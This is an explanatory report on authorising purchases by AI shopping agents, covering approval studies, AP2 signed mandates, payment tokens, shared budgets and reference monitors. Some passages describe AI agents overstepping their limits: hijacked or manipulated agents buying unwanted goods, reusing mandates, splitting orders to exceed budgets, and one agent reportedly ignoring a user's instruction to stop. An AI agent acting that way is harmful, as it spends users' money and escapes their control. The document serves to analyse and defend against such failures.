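In 60% of the purchases the models made on weak product information, the same model had also recorded that the information was missing or contradictory. The researchers then had a separate, cheaper model check whether the product information answered the shopper's main concern, and ask for confirmation if it did not. This stopped every purchase based on weak information. With the most permissive instructions, it needed 181 confirmations, compared with 657 if the agent had asked every time. The result is promising but probably overstates how well the checker works, because the researchers had deliberately removed or muddled the information in the weak cases and did not try the checker in a real shop.

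No single threshold will suit everyone. Even when the product fitted, the price was normal and returns were allowed, participants withheld permission for an automatic purchase in 37 of 63 judgements. Software could predict much of a person's pattern from 30 to 40 of their earlier answers. Few shoppers would answer that many practice questions, so a provider would be tempted to learn from their everyday approvals instead, but these are useful only if people give them deliberately.

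### Whether people read approval screens

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep working rather than growing trust. This weakens the case for the offer that Visa's Jack Forestell imagined, in which an agent stops checking with its user after a thousand approvals, because the user may have given those approvals without reviewing the requests.

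*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that handle computer files. Inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, actions had gone through automatically, in some cases because the user had turned off prompts that could number in the hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt did not explain what the action would do. Some reports fall into both groups. Because the study covers only reported failures, it doesn't show how often approval works. The reports suggest that a shopping agent should show the consequences of a purchase, such as "final sale" or "renews at $5 a month", as well as the product code and total.

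### Approving each purchase or approving limits

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared approving each action with setting rules in advance. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved or refused every action. For another, a model reviewed the actions automatically. The third group set rules beforehand for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

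The advance rules gave the weakest protection. They blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action, and 14.5 points less than the automatic review. The main reason is that participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent acted. Participants then approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. The other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

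Approving every action was also far from reliable. The 35 people in the rules group each set four rules and together faced 245 overreaching actions, about 60% of which went ahead. The rate was 20 points lower when people approved every action, so about 40% still got through. Fewer prompts did not make people more careful. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the rules group approved overreach at the highest rate, and its members did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting the rules.

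These results may not apply to AP2 mandates. Yan's categories were broad, and a person who wants shoes can't realistically choose "never" for spending money. A user who sets a $150 maximum for one listed product decides much more in advance. The participants were also supervising a simulated agent, and they might have read more carefully if it had been using their own card.

The two kinds of approval catch different mistakes. The $150 limit stops the $161 pair even if the principal reviews nothing further. Approving the finished order can catch purchase (c), because the principal had not seen the membership offer when they approved the limits. A provider could combine the two by letting the agent buy alone when the limits cover everything in the order, and having it ask the principal when the shop adds a renewing charge, a no-returns condition or anything else the limits do not cover. The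 agent would then interrupt the principal less often, and only about things they had not already decided.

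## Signed mandates and how they are verified

Once the principal has approved the limits on the running shoes and left, a shop that receives the order has only the agent's claim that it was authorised. A hijacked agent could invent a $300 limit, and an honest one could misstate the real limit. AP2 therefore has the agent carry a signed copy of the limits, which the shop and the payment companies can check.

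### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. A shop that keeps the hash of an order can therefore check whether a later order is identical.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer signs a document with a private key, which they keep secret. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that text. The signature is not evidence that the text is true or that the signer read it.

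### The parties in AP2

Google released version 0.2 of AP2 in April 2026, according to *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026). AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* leaves further standardisation to two working groups at the FIDO Alliance, so details may change. The current version has five roles:

- the shopping agent finds the goods, prepares the order and makes the purchase;
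- the trusted surface shows the principal the limits and obtains their consent;
- the merchant supplies the order and its price;
- the credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the principal's payment details and releases a token for the purchase;
- the merchant's payment processor takes the payment.

One company can play several of these roles, and a shop can have its payment processor carry out its checks.

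The agent carries two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay and to whom. It goes to the credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network. Each mandate starts as an open mandate, which sets limits for a future purchase. The agent later adds a closed mandate, which applies to a single transaction.

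### One unattended purchase

Suppose the open mandates for the shoes list several suitable pairs in size 9, a quantity of one, some approved shops, a maximum of $150 and an expiry time on Friday. The agent finds a pair at $147. AP2's *Flow Examples* describes the next steps.

1. The trusted surface signs the two open mandates once the principal has approved them. Both contain the agent's public key, so only an agent with the matching private key can use them. The open payment mandate also contains the hash of the open checkout mandate, which stops anyone from combining the $150 limit with a different shopping list.
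2. The principal leaves. The agent puts the shoes in a basket, and the shop signs the checkout, a record of the items, the price and any other terms the shop includes.
3. The agent writes a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate. Both contain the hash of the signed checkout, and each also contains the hash of the open mandate it relies on. The agent signs them with its private key.
4. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, which checks them and returns a payment token. The credential provider may involve the card network at this point.
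5. The agent sends the token and both checkout mandates to the shop. The shop checks the mandates and asks its payment processor to take $147.
6. The processor checks that the payment mandates in the token belong to this checkout, and takes the payment.
7. The shop returns a signed receipt with an order number, and the processor returns a signed receipt for the payment. Each receipt contains the hash of the closed mandate it refers to.

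A party that rejects a mandate must also return a signed receipt, with a code for the error. After a successful purchase, the agent usually can't use the open mandate again. (Mandates for repeated purchases need extra rules.)

The checkout hash prevents late changes to the order. In AP2's worked example, an agent buys a $199 pair of gold trainers under a $200 limit, and both closed mandates contain the same 43-character hash. If the shop raised the price to $209 after signing the checkout, the new checkout would have a different hash and would not match the mandates.

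When the principal is present, they see the shop's final checkout on the trusted surface, which signs the closed mandates directly.

### Whose signature it is

"The principal signs the mandate" can mean two things in AP2. In one arrangement, the principal already has a digital credential from an issuer the shop trusts, and keeps it in a wallet or similar app. The app signs the mandate after the principal agrees, and the shop relies on the issuer to have chosen an app that properly asks for that agreement. The principal can use one credential with many agents.

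In the other arrangement, the agent's provider shows the limits in its own app and signs with its own key. This is easier to set up, but the signature shows that the provider vouches for the user's consent, so each shop must decide which providers to trust. AP2 requires the provider to keep this key out of the agent's reach, because an agent that could use it could approve its own limits, and every later check would pass.

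The trusted surface must display what it signs. In AP2's example of a request to a wallet, the agent supplies the text for the confirmation screen (one adult Holland Lop rabbit, $150) separately from the mandate. If the wallet displayed that text without comparing it with the mandate, the principal could sign a mandate that differs from what they read. Aviv and colleagues make faithful display the first of their eight security requirements.

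### Who checks what

No single party checks all the limits.

| Party | What it checks | What the mandate it checks leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| **Merchant** | The signatures on the checkout mandates; the hash of its latest checkout; whether the items, quantity and shop are permitted | The $150 limit |
| **Credential provider, and the card network if involved** | The signatures on the payment mandates; whether the amount, payee, payment method and date are permitted | The items |
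| **Payment processor** | Whether the token and its payment mandates belong to this checkout | The items |

This division protects the principal's privacy. It may also keep the price down, since a shop that knew about the $150 limit would have a reason to charge close to it.

The shop has a conflict of interest because it decides whether its own sale is permitted and makes money if it is. By then, the credential provider has already released the token without seeing the items. A dishonest shop could therefore charge for goods outside the limits. Anyone who later obtained the mandates and the checkout could rerun the check and prove the violation, but the principal would already have paid.

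A check on the agent's side can catch some of these orders earlier. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests that ordinary code inspect each closed mandate before it is signed with the agent's key. If the checkout broke a limit, the code would block the signature, and the agent would have no valid mandate to send.

The agent also hides the parts of a mandate that a shop does not need. An open mandate can store each approved shop as a hash of the shop's details combined with random characters. The agent reveals to each shop only that shop's entry, so the shop learns that it is on the list but not which competitors are.

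A hijacked agent can't get round a list of approved shops by hiding entries, because the shop must appear among the revealed entries. Hiding entries can only make an order fail. A list of forbidden shops would be riskier, because hiding a shop's entry would remove the ban on it. AP2 defines no such list, but a developer who added one should make every entry visible.

### Why the checks run in deterministic code

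A merchant may use a language model to talk to the agent, but AP2 requires deterministic code for the checks. If a model decided whether an order was within the limits, a product description could mislead it, just as it could mislead the shopping agent. The model might also give a different answer if it checked the same order again. Code that compares 14,700 cents with a limit of 15,000 avoids both problems.

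Deterministic code can still contain mistakes, especially if the specification is unclear. For example, AP2's documents differ on how to hide the contents of a checkout from the payment companies, which receive its hash. If the checkout contained nothing random, a company could hash many likely orders until one matched. AP2's specification therefore requires a type of signature that includes a random number, which makes the order impossible to guess in practice. But AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* accepts other signatures if the checkout contains enough randomness from another source. Two developers could each follow one of these documents and build systems that reject each other's orders.

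The checks are also useless if the agent can avoid them, for example by paying through the shop's ordinary website. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a common format in which agents and shops exchange catalogues and orders, partly addresses this. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* (2026) requires the shop to refuse to complete an order that lacks a checkout mandate, once the shop and the agent's platform have agreed to use AP2. This does not protect a user whose agent has a stored card number and visits a shop that has never adopted AP2.

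### The four shoe purchases

The amount is the easiest limit to check. Checking the items takes a little more work, because a mandate can contain several requirements, and more than one product may be acceptable for each.

Suppose the principal wants one pair that is either red or blue, and a second pair that must be red. The basket contains a red pair and a blue pair. If the software assigns the red pair to the first requirement, the blue pair can't meet the second, and a valid order fails. It should assign them the other way round. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* suggests solving this as a maximum-flow problem, a standard type of calculation that here finds the largest number of items that can be matched to requirements. If that number is F, the order passes when

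F = number of items required = number of items in the checkout.

The first equality fails if a required item is missing, and the second fails if the agent has added something. Suppose the mandate is for one pair of shoes and the agent orders the shoes and $30 insoles. F is 1, which equals the number of required items but not the number of items in the checkout, which is 2, so the shop must refuse the order.

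For the four purchases in the running-shoe example, we assume that the agent pays before the mandates expire and that the shoes in (a), (b) and (c) are on the list of acceptable products.

| Purchase | Check of items and shop | Check of amount and payee | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **(a)** A suitable pair at $147 from a listed shop | Passes | Passes, because 14,700 is below 15,000 | Accepted |
| **(b)** A pair at $161 from a listed shop | Would pass | Fails, because 16,100 is above 15,000 | Refused |
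| **(c)** A pair at $145 from a listed shop, with a paid membership that renews | Passes if the membership is not a separate item | Passes, because 14,500 is below 15,000 | Accepted |
| **(d)** A suitable pair within the price limit, from an unlisted shop | Fails, because the shop is not on the list | Fails, because the payee is not on the list | Refused |

In (b), the credential provider refuses to release a token, so the shop never receives a valid order. The agent can still ask the principal to approve the $161 checkout directly.

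Purchase (c) passes the checks without anyone forging a signature or lying about the order. The shop might record the membership as a delivery option and include the renewal terms in the checkout it signs. AP2's sample checkout has fields for the delivery and returns policies alongside the list of items, but neither of the protocol's two checkout limits applies to those fields. The closed mandates would then link the principal's authority to a checkout that includes the membership, even though no check had covered the membership.

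The shop could pause the order, because AP2 lets a merchant ask the user to come back and confirm a purchase when the merchant is unsure it can meet the user's needs. But a shop that designed its checkout to sell memberships has little reason to ask for that confirmation.

Purchase (d) would probably fail even without the list of shops. AP2 matches products by ID, which is often a stock number, and the unlisted shop may use a different number for the same shoe.

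### What a valid chain proves

The open mandate, the closed mandate and the signed checkout form a chain. If every check passes, the verifiers have good evidence that a recognised authority (the issuer's wallet or the agent provider, depending on the arrangement) approved the limits, that the agent named in the mandate acted under them, and that this checkout met them.

The agent's signature shows only which key signed the closed mandate. A hijacked agent still has its key, so its signature looks exactly like that of an agent working properly. The signature also doesn't show which model was running or why it chose the shoes.

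A valid chain also doesn't prove that the limits matched what the user wanted. The signatures and hashes would all be correct even for the British buyer whose agent listed American 9s. Aviv and colleagues include enforcing the limits among their eight security requirements, but they state that this requirement doesn't assume the limits represent the user's wishes.

Similarly, the shop's signature proves that the shop offered a size 9 at $147, so the shop can't later claim to have offered something else, but it doesn't prove that the shop sent a size 9.

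AP2's security document claims that the limits strictly bound the worst "financial and logical impacts", even if the agent chooses badly. This is largely right for the payment itself. If the user has approved four pairs at two shops for up to $150, a hijacked agent with no other way to pay can buy the least suitable of the four and overpay for it, but it can't spend more than $150.

The claim is too strong for other commitments, such as the later membership fees in purchase (c). The bound is also loose if the mandate's limits are loose. An agent with a mandate to buy any of 500 products for up to $2,000 could pass every check and still waste most of the money.

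### Manipulation before signing

Two security studies found that an attacker can cause a valid but unwanted purchase by influencing the agent before anyone signs. *Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta, 2026) tested a shopping agent built on version 0.1 of AP2. Manipulated content put the attacker's product first in all ten trials without invalidating any mandate. Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 threats to version 0.2, rated eight high in at least one of five deployment architectures, and demonstrated all eight on their own testbed.

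Neither study shows how often such attacks would succeed in a commercial product. Debi and colleagues tested one model with one request for basketball shoes. The attack succeeded in all ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate as low as 74%. Their agent also needed the user to approve the basket, so an attentive user could have refused the wrong shoes. Aviv and colleagues built a testbed because they could find no complete public deployment of AP2.

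In an unattended purchase, the signed limits restrict what an attacker can do after the user has left. They don't protect the user if a malicious page influenced the agent's draft of those limits and the user signed it without noticing.

### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

In March 2026, Mastercard announced a related design, Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) describes a tamper-resistant record that links the confirmed identity of the cardholder who authorised the agent, the cardholder's instructions, and the agent's dealings with the retailer. As in AP2, each party sees only the details it needs. Mastercard published the specification openly and designed it to work with AP2, UCP and other protocols, including those of rival payment networks.

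AP2 and Verifiable Intent differ mainly in emphasis. AP2 defines who must check each limit before a purchase goes through. Fourez, Mastercard's chief digital officer, presents Verifiable Intent mainly as a shared record that retailers, banks and customers can consult. If the agent is acting alone, a retailer can use the record to decide whether to ask the customer for further confirmation.

Fourez introduces the design by asking how people can know that an agent did "exactly what we asked — and nothing more". The answer depends on what the record stores as the customer's instructions, and he does not specify this. If it kept the words "no subscription", a reviewer could see that purchase (c) broke the instruction. If it kept only the five limits that software made from those words, the record would support the shop.

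### Scoped payment tokens

OpenAI and Stripe took a simpler approach in their Agentic Commerce Protocol. According to Stripe's *Build the Agentic Commerce Protocol checkout endpoints*, an agent creates a checkout with the buyer's details and a list of items, can update it, and then completes it. To pay, the agent gives the shop a scoped payment token, which lets the shop charge the buyer up to a maximum amount. The token works only for that shop and expires after a set time.

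A token with a $150 maximum would stop the shop from charging $161 for the shoes in (b), and a thief could not spend it at another shop. The token would not stop purchase (c), because $145 is below the maximum and the seller is the right one.

Unlike AP2's checkout mandate, the token does not carry the principal's list of acceptable goods. If the principal wanted shoes, the seller could charge $140 for a blender without exceeding the token's limits. The principal therefore depends on the agent and its provider to get the items right, or on their own review of the order. This weakness matters less when the principal sees and approves every purchase, as in ChatGPT Wallet, than when the agent buys unattended.

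Because the token is simpler, a shop can accept it without learning to interpret a mandate, and developers have fewer rules to misread. The two designs can also work together, since an AP2 credential provider releases a payment token after checking the payment mandate. The mandate then determines whether the agent gets a token, and the token limits what the shop can charge.

A shop may still have to support several of these systems. *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the three large payment companies are working to make theirs compatible. Biometric Update's *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve* reports that EMVCo, which manages technical standards for payment cards, has also published a framework for communicating a buyer's intent along with the payment. EMVCo asked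 for comments on the framework by 30 September, so it is not yet a finished standard.

### What AP2 leaves out

According to its documentation, AP2 does not specify how an agent works out what the principal wants, or how an agent holding several mandates chooses which one to present. A principal might have one mandate for running shoes and another for a child's school shoes, and an agent that used the wrong one could buy a permitted product for the wrong task.

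The current version does not define how one shopping agent can pass a mandate to another. If a general assistant handed the shoe purchase to a specialist agent, the open mandate would still contain the assistant's key, so the specialist could not sign with its own. The assistant could sign on the specialist's behalf, but the shop would have no evidence that a second agent had chosen the shoes.

AP2 also leaves shops to decide whether to deal only with agents they recognise. It specifies how to verify mandates and receipts in a dispute, but not how long to keep them or who should win.

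The protocol also leaves the issuing bank to decide, as usual, whether to approve a payment. Even after every mandate has passed verification, the bank can decline the $147 payment or ask the cardholder to confirm it. If the principal misses the request, the shoes may not arrive by Friday even though the agent did everything correctly.

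## Limits that hold across many payments

A valid chain of mandates shows only that one checkout met the principal's limits, so an agent can exceed its authority through purchases that each pass every check. This can happen if the agent uses one approval twice, spends a shared budget at shops that can't see each other's orders, or places two orders at the same time.

### Two $90 orders on a $150 budget

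Suppose a user gives an agent $150 to spend on running gear, in as many orders as it needs. The agent finds a jacket for $90 at one shop and a watch for $90 at another. If each order is checked separately against the $150 limit, both will pass because each is under it, and the user will pay $180.

*Global Coherence* (2026) proves the general point that agents that check only their own spending can't protect a shared budget, because none of them can see the total. A running total, like the one in the spending program described earlier, solves this only if the software checks and updates it in a single step.

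| | Check first, update later | Check and update in one step |
|---|---|---|
| **Jacket order arrives** | Total is $0, so $90 passes | Total is $0, so $90 passes and the total becomes $90 |
| **Watch order arrives a moment later** | Total is still $0, so $90 passes | $90 + $90 = $180, so the order fails |
| **Amount spent** | $180 | $90 |

Programmers call a step atomic if nothing else can happen partway through it. In the middle column, the watch order passed because the total was already out of date. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) calls this stale authorization. Giving the checking software the latest total doesn't prevent this, because the software doesn't control the updates that may change that total.

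Another company usually handles the payment, so the software can't pay and update its total in one step. The ledger in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) therefore records the payee and the maximum amount before it asks the payment provider to issue something the agent can spend, such as a single-use card. If the software crashes after recording a $90 maximum but before the card is issued, the ledger counts $90 that nobody can spend, and the user might miss a purchase until someone corrects the total. If the card were issued first, a crash could leave the agent with a working card that the ledger doesn't count.

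A shared ledger works only if every payment passes through it. The alternative in *Global Coherence* is to divide the budget beforehand. Spending from two $75 allowances can't exceed $150 in total, even if nobody compares them. But neither allowance would pay for the $90 jacket, even if the agent had spent nothing from the other.

### One approval used twice

A user can also pay twice for the same thing without any attacker. This can happen when the shop takes the payment but its reply gets lost, so the agent tries again. Muse's double hotel booking in Santa Monica may have happened this way, since Muse reported that a successful payment had failed.

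The usual protection against duplicate charges is an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent attaches to a request and reuses on any retry. A shop that recognises the key returns the earlier result instead of charging again. The shop has to look up and record the key in one atomic step. Otherwise, if two copies of the request arrive together, it could find the key unused both times and charge twice.

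*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) checks four protocols for double charges and other faults. It translates their specifications into formal models and analyses them with Tamarin, a program that tries to prove that a property holds in every run of a model or to find a run that breaks it.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol requires an idempotency key in its ordinary web interface, but the key is optional in the version for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to tools. In the formal model, repeating a request without a key could repeat the payment and the order. The researchers found a related problem in the Machine Payments Protocol, which agents use to pay for web services, where a simple retry started a second payment if the first had succeeded but delivery had failed.

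These results show what the specifications allow but don't measure how often customers pay twice. A careful shop can require a key even if the protocol doesn't.

### The zero-trust study of AP2

An attacker could exploit the same gap by copying a valid mandate, perhaps from a developer's log, and sending it again. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, by four eBay researchers (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), describes a gateway designed to stop this. The paper doesn't name the version of AP2 they studied, but it dates from February 2026, two months before version 0.2.

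The gateway sits between the agent and the shop. Besides the signature and expiry time, it checks two things:

- **One-time use.** Each mandate contains a unique value called a nonce. The gateway records the nonce when it first sees it and rejects any later mandate with the same one. The lookup and the recording are a single atomic step.
- **Context.** Each mandate contains a hash of details such as the task, the agent, the shop and the permitted action. The gateway recalculates the hash from the request it has received and rejects the request if the two differ.

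The researchers simulated many agents sending requests at once to a mock shop, and compared four versions of the gateway.

| Checks in use | Same mandate sent again in the same context | Mandate redirected to another context |
|---|---|---|
| **Signature and expiry only** | Missed | Missed |
| **With one-time use** | Blocked | Missed |
| **With context** | Missed | Blocked |
| **With both** | Blocked | Blocked |

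The full gateway blocked every attack and rejected no legitimate requests. This is only modest evidence for the gateway, because the researchers chose attacks that its two checks were designed to catch and compared it with a baseline that had neither check. The more useful result is that neither check can replace the other. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the gateway can't help if someone manipulates a legitimate agent into obtaining and using a valid mandate for the wrong purchase.

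Verification took about 3.7 milliseconds on average at 10,000 requests a second. Checking the signature took 2.5 milliseconds, recording the nonce took 1.0 and checking the context took 0.2. A verifier has to check the signature anyway, so the extra protection added about 1.2 milliseconds. A registry shared by companies in different countries would probably be slower.

The registry used about 12 megabytes at its peak in a test that lasted only ten seconds. The gateway has to store each nonce for as long as someone could reuse the mandate. With the 60-second window the researchers propose, the same traffic would need roughly 70 megabytes, which is still small. Mandates that stay valid for days would need far more.

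### What AP2 version 0.2 changed

Version 0.2 covers most of the context check. The checkout hash stops a thief from using a stolen closed mandate for a different order, and the sample mandates name their intended recipient.

The rules on one-time use are weaker. AP2 forbids the agent to sign a second closed mandate under the same open mandate until it has a receipt showing that the first was rejected. But AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so this rule relies on a potential attacker to restrain itself. Credential providers, card networks and payment processors may reject overlapping mandates but don't have to. Jiang and colleagues include this among the known weaknesses they reproduced.

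To stop a hijacked agent from using the same open mandate twice, the verifier would have to record that the mandate had been used. It could recognise the mandate by its hash, which appears in both closed mandates. Checking nonces wouldn't be enough, because the agent could sign two closed mandates with different nonces. The code that inspects closed mandates before signing could also block the second one, provided that the language model can't alter the receipts. Everyone else would then have to trust the agent's provider to have set this up properly.

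Version 0.2 also defines limits for repeated purchases. The recurrence limit controls how often the agent may reuse a payment mandate and can set a maximum number of uses. The `payment.budget` limit caps the total amount. Before accepting a payment, the verifier adds it to the amounts in earlier closed mandates and refuses it if the sum is over the cap. With a $150 budget, a second $90 order should fail.

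Whether it fails depends on details that AP2 leaves open. Under the rule, the verifier must update the total after approving a payment, but the check and the update don't have to be atomic. AP2 also doesn't specify who keeps the total. If the mandate allows both a card and a bank account from different companies, each company might keep its own total and accept $90.

The recurrence rule is ambiguous too. A use passes if the maximum is greater than or equal to the "current occurrences", which may or may not include the use being checked. A verifier that counts only earlier uses would allow 13 orders under a mandate for 12.

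The limits can also frustrate the principal by blocking purchases they want. The budget counts closed mandates, not completed payments, so an order that the bank declines could still use up $90. An open checkout mandate also can't be split across several orders. If it lists shoes and socks, the agent can't buy the shoes from one shop and the socks from another. AP2's developers may allow splitting later, but they would first need a way to prevent duplicate orders.

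### When approved payments can change

Even under a correct budget, an agent can pay the wrong people if it holds approvals for several versions of the same plan. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) studies how to limit the damage.

In one example, a finance agent has to make four payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer approves the original recipients, one alternative recipient for each payment, and a rule that at most one recipient may change. This gives five acceptable plans: no change, or a change to any one of the four payments. The payer later decides to change the recipient of the 12-unit payment. The payments fall due before the payment system can verify that decision, and an attacker has taken over the agent.

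One possible control caps the total amount sent to alternative recipients. The cap has to be at least 12 units so that the payer can redirect the largest payment. But the attacker can then redirect three payments of 4 and send all 12 units to the old recipient. The other control allows one replacement, whatever its size.

| Payment | Correct recipient | Worst case with a cap of 12 units | Worst case with a limit of one replacement |
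|---|---|---|---|
| **12** | Alternative | Original (wrong) | Original (wrong) |
| **4** | Original | Alternative (wrong) | Alternative (wrong) |
| **4** | Original | Alternative (wrong) | Original |
| **4** | Original | Alternative (wrong) | Original |
| **Units sent to the wrong recipient** | | **24** | **16** |

No rule can guarantee a loss below 16 while still letting all five plans finish on time. To see why, suppose the payer had instead decided to change the first 4-unit payment. The system would have to accept 12 units to the original recipient, 4 to an alternative and the other two payments as planned. An attacker can submit these same payments, shown in the last column, when the payer has actually chosen to change the 12-unit payment. The system has no information that distinguishes the two cases, so it must accept both or refuse both.

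More generally, if the payer allows up to q changes of recipient and the amounts stay the same, the unavoidable loss is the sum of the 2q largest payments, or of all payments if there are fewer than 2q. Half of these payments go to old recipients who should have been replaced, and half to alternatives who shouldn't have been used.

If the system can verify the payer's current plan before each payment is due, it can refuse every wrong payment. Later evidence can still help if some payments can wait for it. Suppose the 12-unit payment can wait for verification but the other three can't. The worst case is then two wrong payments of 4 units each, 8 units in total.

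### How much the count limit helps

Replacing the amount cap with the count limit cuts the worst case in the example by a third. That is the largest reduction possible for four payments with one change, so the example makes the method look better than it is. Zheng and colleagues calculated the reduction for two other sets of amounts, one from IBM's simulated bank transactions and one from a catalogue of payment test cases.

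| Payments in a batch | Changes allowed | Reduction, IBM amounts | Reduction, test-case amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | 1 | 8.20% | 2.88% |
| **16 to 64** | A quarter of the payments | 16.23–16.88% | 10.12–12.52% |
| **64** | 1 | 1.32% | 0.58% |
| **Any size tested** | Half or more of the payments | None | None |

The researchers had rearranged the test-case amounts into new batches. When they kept the original 760 payment sequences and allowed one change, the reduction was only 2.69%; 286 sequences improved and 474 stayed the same. They also tested both controls in software from MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet, using eight payments and two permitted changes. All 37 acceptable plans went through under both controls, and the count limit reduced the worst case by 13.74%.

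These percentages compare calculated worst cases, not actual losses, and the researchers widened their tests after earlier results showed small gains. Three of the four authors are affiliated with FluxA, a payments company that may have a commercial interest in the method. The proof doesn't depend on that interest, and the authors acknowledge that an ordinary count limit gives the same protection if it is set correctly. They didn't test the method with AP2, whose restrictions on overlapping mandates might prevent the situation.

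### Passing authority to a second agent

A general assistant might hand the search for running gear to a specialist agent. Each handover should only narrow the limits, for example by lowering the maximum, shortening the list of shops or setting an earlier expiry time. The verifier can enforce this by checking the purchase against every set of limits in the chain, including the principal's. If the assistant gives the specialist a $200 limit under a $150 mandate, an order for $161 still fails.

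AP2's verification rules would work this way, because they require a verifier to check every limit in every open mandate it receives. But AP2 still has no standard method for the handover. The Agentic Commerce Protocol ties each payment token to one checkout session, so an agent that hands a token to another agent should be authorising only that purchase. This is safe, but it is of little use when a specialist agent still has to choose the shop.

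When an assistant hands over spending authority to several agents, narrowing each agent's limit separately isn't enough. Suppose an assistant with a $150 limit gives two specialists $100 each. Each amount is below $150, but together the specialists could spend $200. The assistant has to give them shares that add up to no more than $150, or have both draw on the same ledger.

### Cancelling authority already in use

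A user who changes their mind can tell the agent to stop, but a hijacked agent may ignore the message, and an assistant may fail to pass it on to a specialist agent. Matt Robb claims that Muse kept sharing his address after he told it not to. Cancellation is more reliable if whoever releases the money checks a shared ledger first. Once the ledger marks the user's mandate as cancelled, the next payment under it fails, whichever agent requests it.

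AP2 recommends short expiry times and a way for users to manage their active mandates. It doesn't require verifiers to check whether the user has cancelled a mandate, so a hijacked agent could keep using its copy of a cancelled mandate until the mandate expires. Developers could add this check, but it would protect users only where verifiers performed it.

MetaMask's software records cancelled permissions on a blockchain and checks that record before each payment. But in the test by Zheng and colleagues, the original and alternative payments all relied on one signed permission, so cancelling it would have blocked the correct payments too. A principal who wants to dismiss one specialist and keep another needs a separate permission for each.

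Cancellation may also come too late for a payment already on its way. Plaid, which provides software for bank transfers, allows a transfer to be cancelled only until it goes to the payment network. Zheng and colleagues also cite an audit of the City University of New York, which lost $544 when someone cashed a cheque that the university had not yet stopped, after a replacement had already been paid. A ledger should therefore keep counting a cancelled payment against the budget until the provider confirms that nobody can collect the money.

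## Checks and monitoring while the agent acts

A shared ledger protects a budget only if the agent cannot pay without going through it, and the same is true of any other limit on an unattended purchase. Software has to check each payment request, and be able to refuse it, before any money moves. Computer scientists call such software a reference monitor, an idea that *Proof-Carrying Contracts* traces to Anderson in 1972.

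### What a reference monitor needs

*Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) gives the three classic requirements for a monitor: nobody can bypass it, it resists tampering, and it is small or well structured enough for someone to evaluate.

The first requirement rules out giving the agent a card number or a shop account with a saved card, because the agent could then pay without going through the monitor. The requirement also affects where to put the monitor. *Kairos* (2026) places it where data enters and leaves the agent's closed-off environment. A monitor attached to the agent's tools would detect only the actions the agent declares.

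To meet the second requirement, the provider must store the rules, running totals and approvals where the agent can't change them. The third is easiest to meet with a short program. *Agenra* (2026) has a core written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs about code. The proofs show that the core applies the installed rules correctly, but the core can't enforce rules that haven't been installed.

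### One purchase request

Suppose the agent has found the $147 running shoes and sends a request to pay for them. The monitor holds the request while ordinary code runs four checks.

1. Does the agent have permission for this type of payment, with these details?
2. Did each detail come from the right place? In *ToolFence* (2026), a value that should come from another tool must appear in that tool's actual output during the current session. The $147 must therefore match the total that the shop's checkout returned, and a figure the agent merely remembers won't do.
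3. Is the payment within the limits on price, shop and date?
4. Has the agent already used this permission? *ToolFence* reserves one use before it sends the request, so two copies can't both pass.

If all four answers are satisfactory, the monitor allows the payment. It refuses payment for the $161 pair because the price breaks a limit. If the checkout declares a renewing charge and the limits don't mention one, the monitor should ask the principal. It should also refuse or ask when it can't get the information it needs.

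*Kairos* argues for monitors that can hold an action as well as allow or refuse it. Whether a user has authorised an action often depends on intentions that nobody could write down in advance, so a monitor that can only allow or refuse will block some legitimate work or release some attacks. *Kairos* holds certain actions until it can decide. If it then refuses a purchase, it must tell the agent, or the agent may tell the user that the order is on its way.

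An approved payment can still fail, but *Agenra* counts the attempt against the agent's quota even if it never learns the outcome.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out the limits of any monitor that watches a program's steps and halts it before a step that would break a rule. The monitor has information about the program's past steps and the one it is about to take, but not about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

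A rule must meet three conditions for such a monitor to enforce it:

- The rule judges each run separately, without comparing it with other runs.
- If a partial run τ breaks the rule, then τ followed by any continuation also breaks it. The program might stop at τ, so the monitor can't wait for a later step to put things right.
- If a run σ breaks the rule, then some finite opening part of it, σᵢ, already does.

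Any rule that meets these three conditions is a safety property. "Spend at most $150" meets them all. The monitor needs to check only the payments in the current run, and it can stop the one that would take the total over $150.

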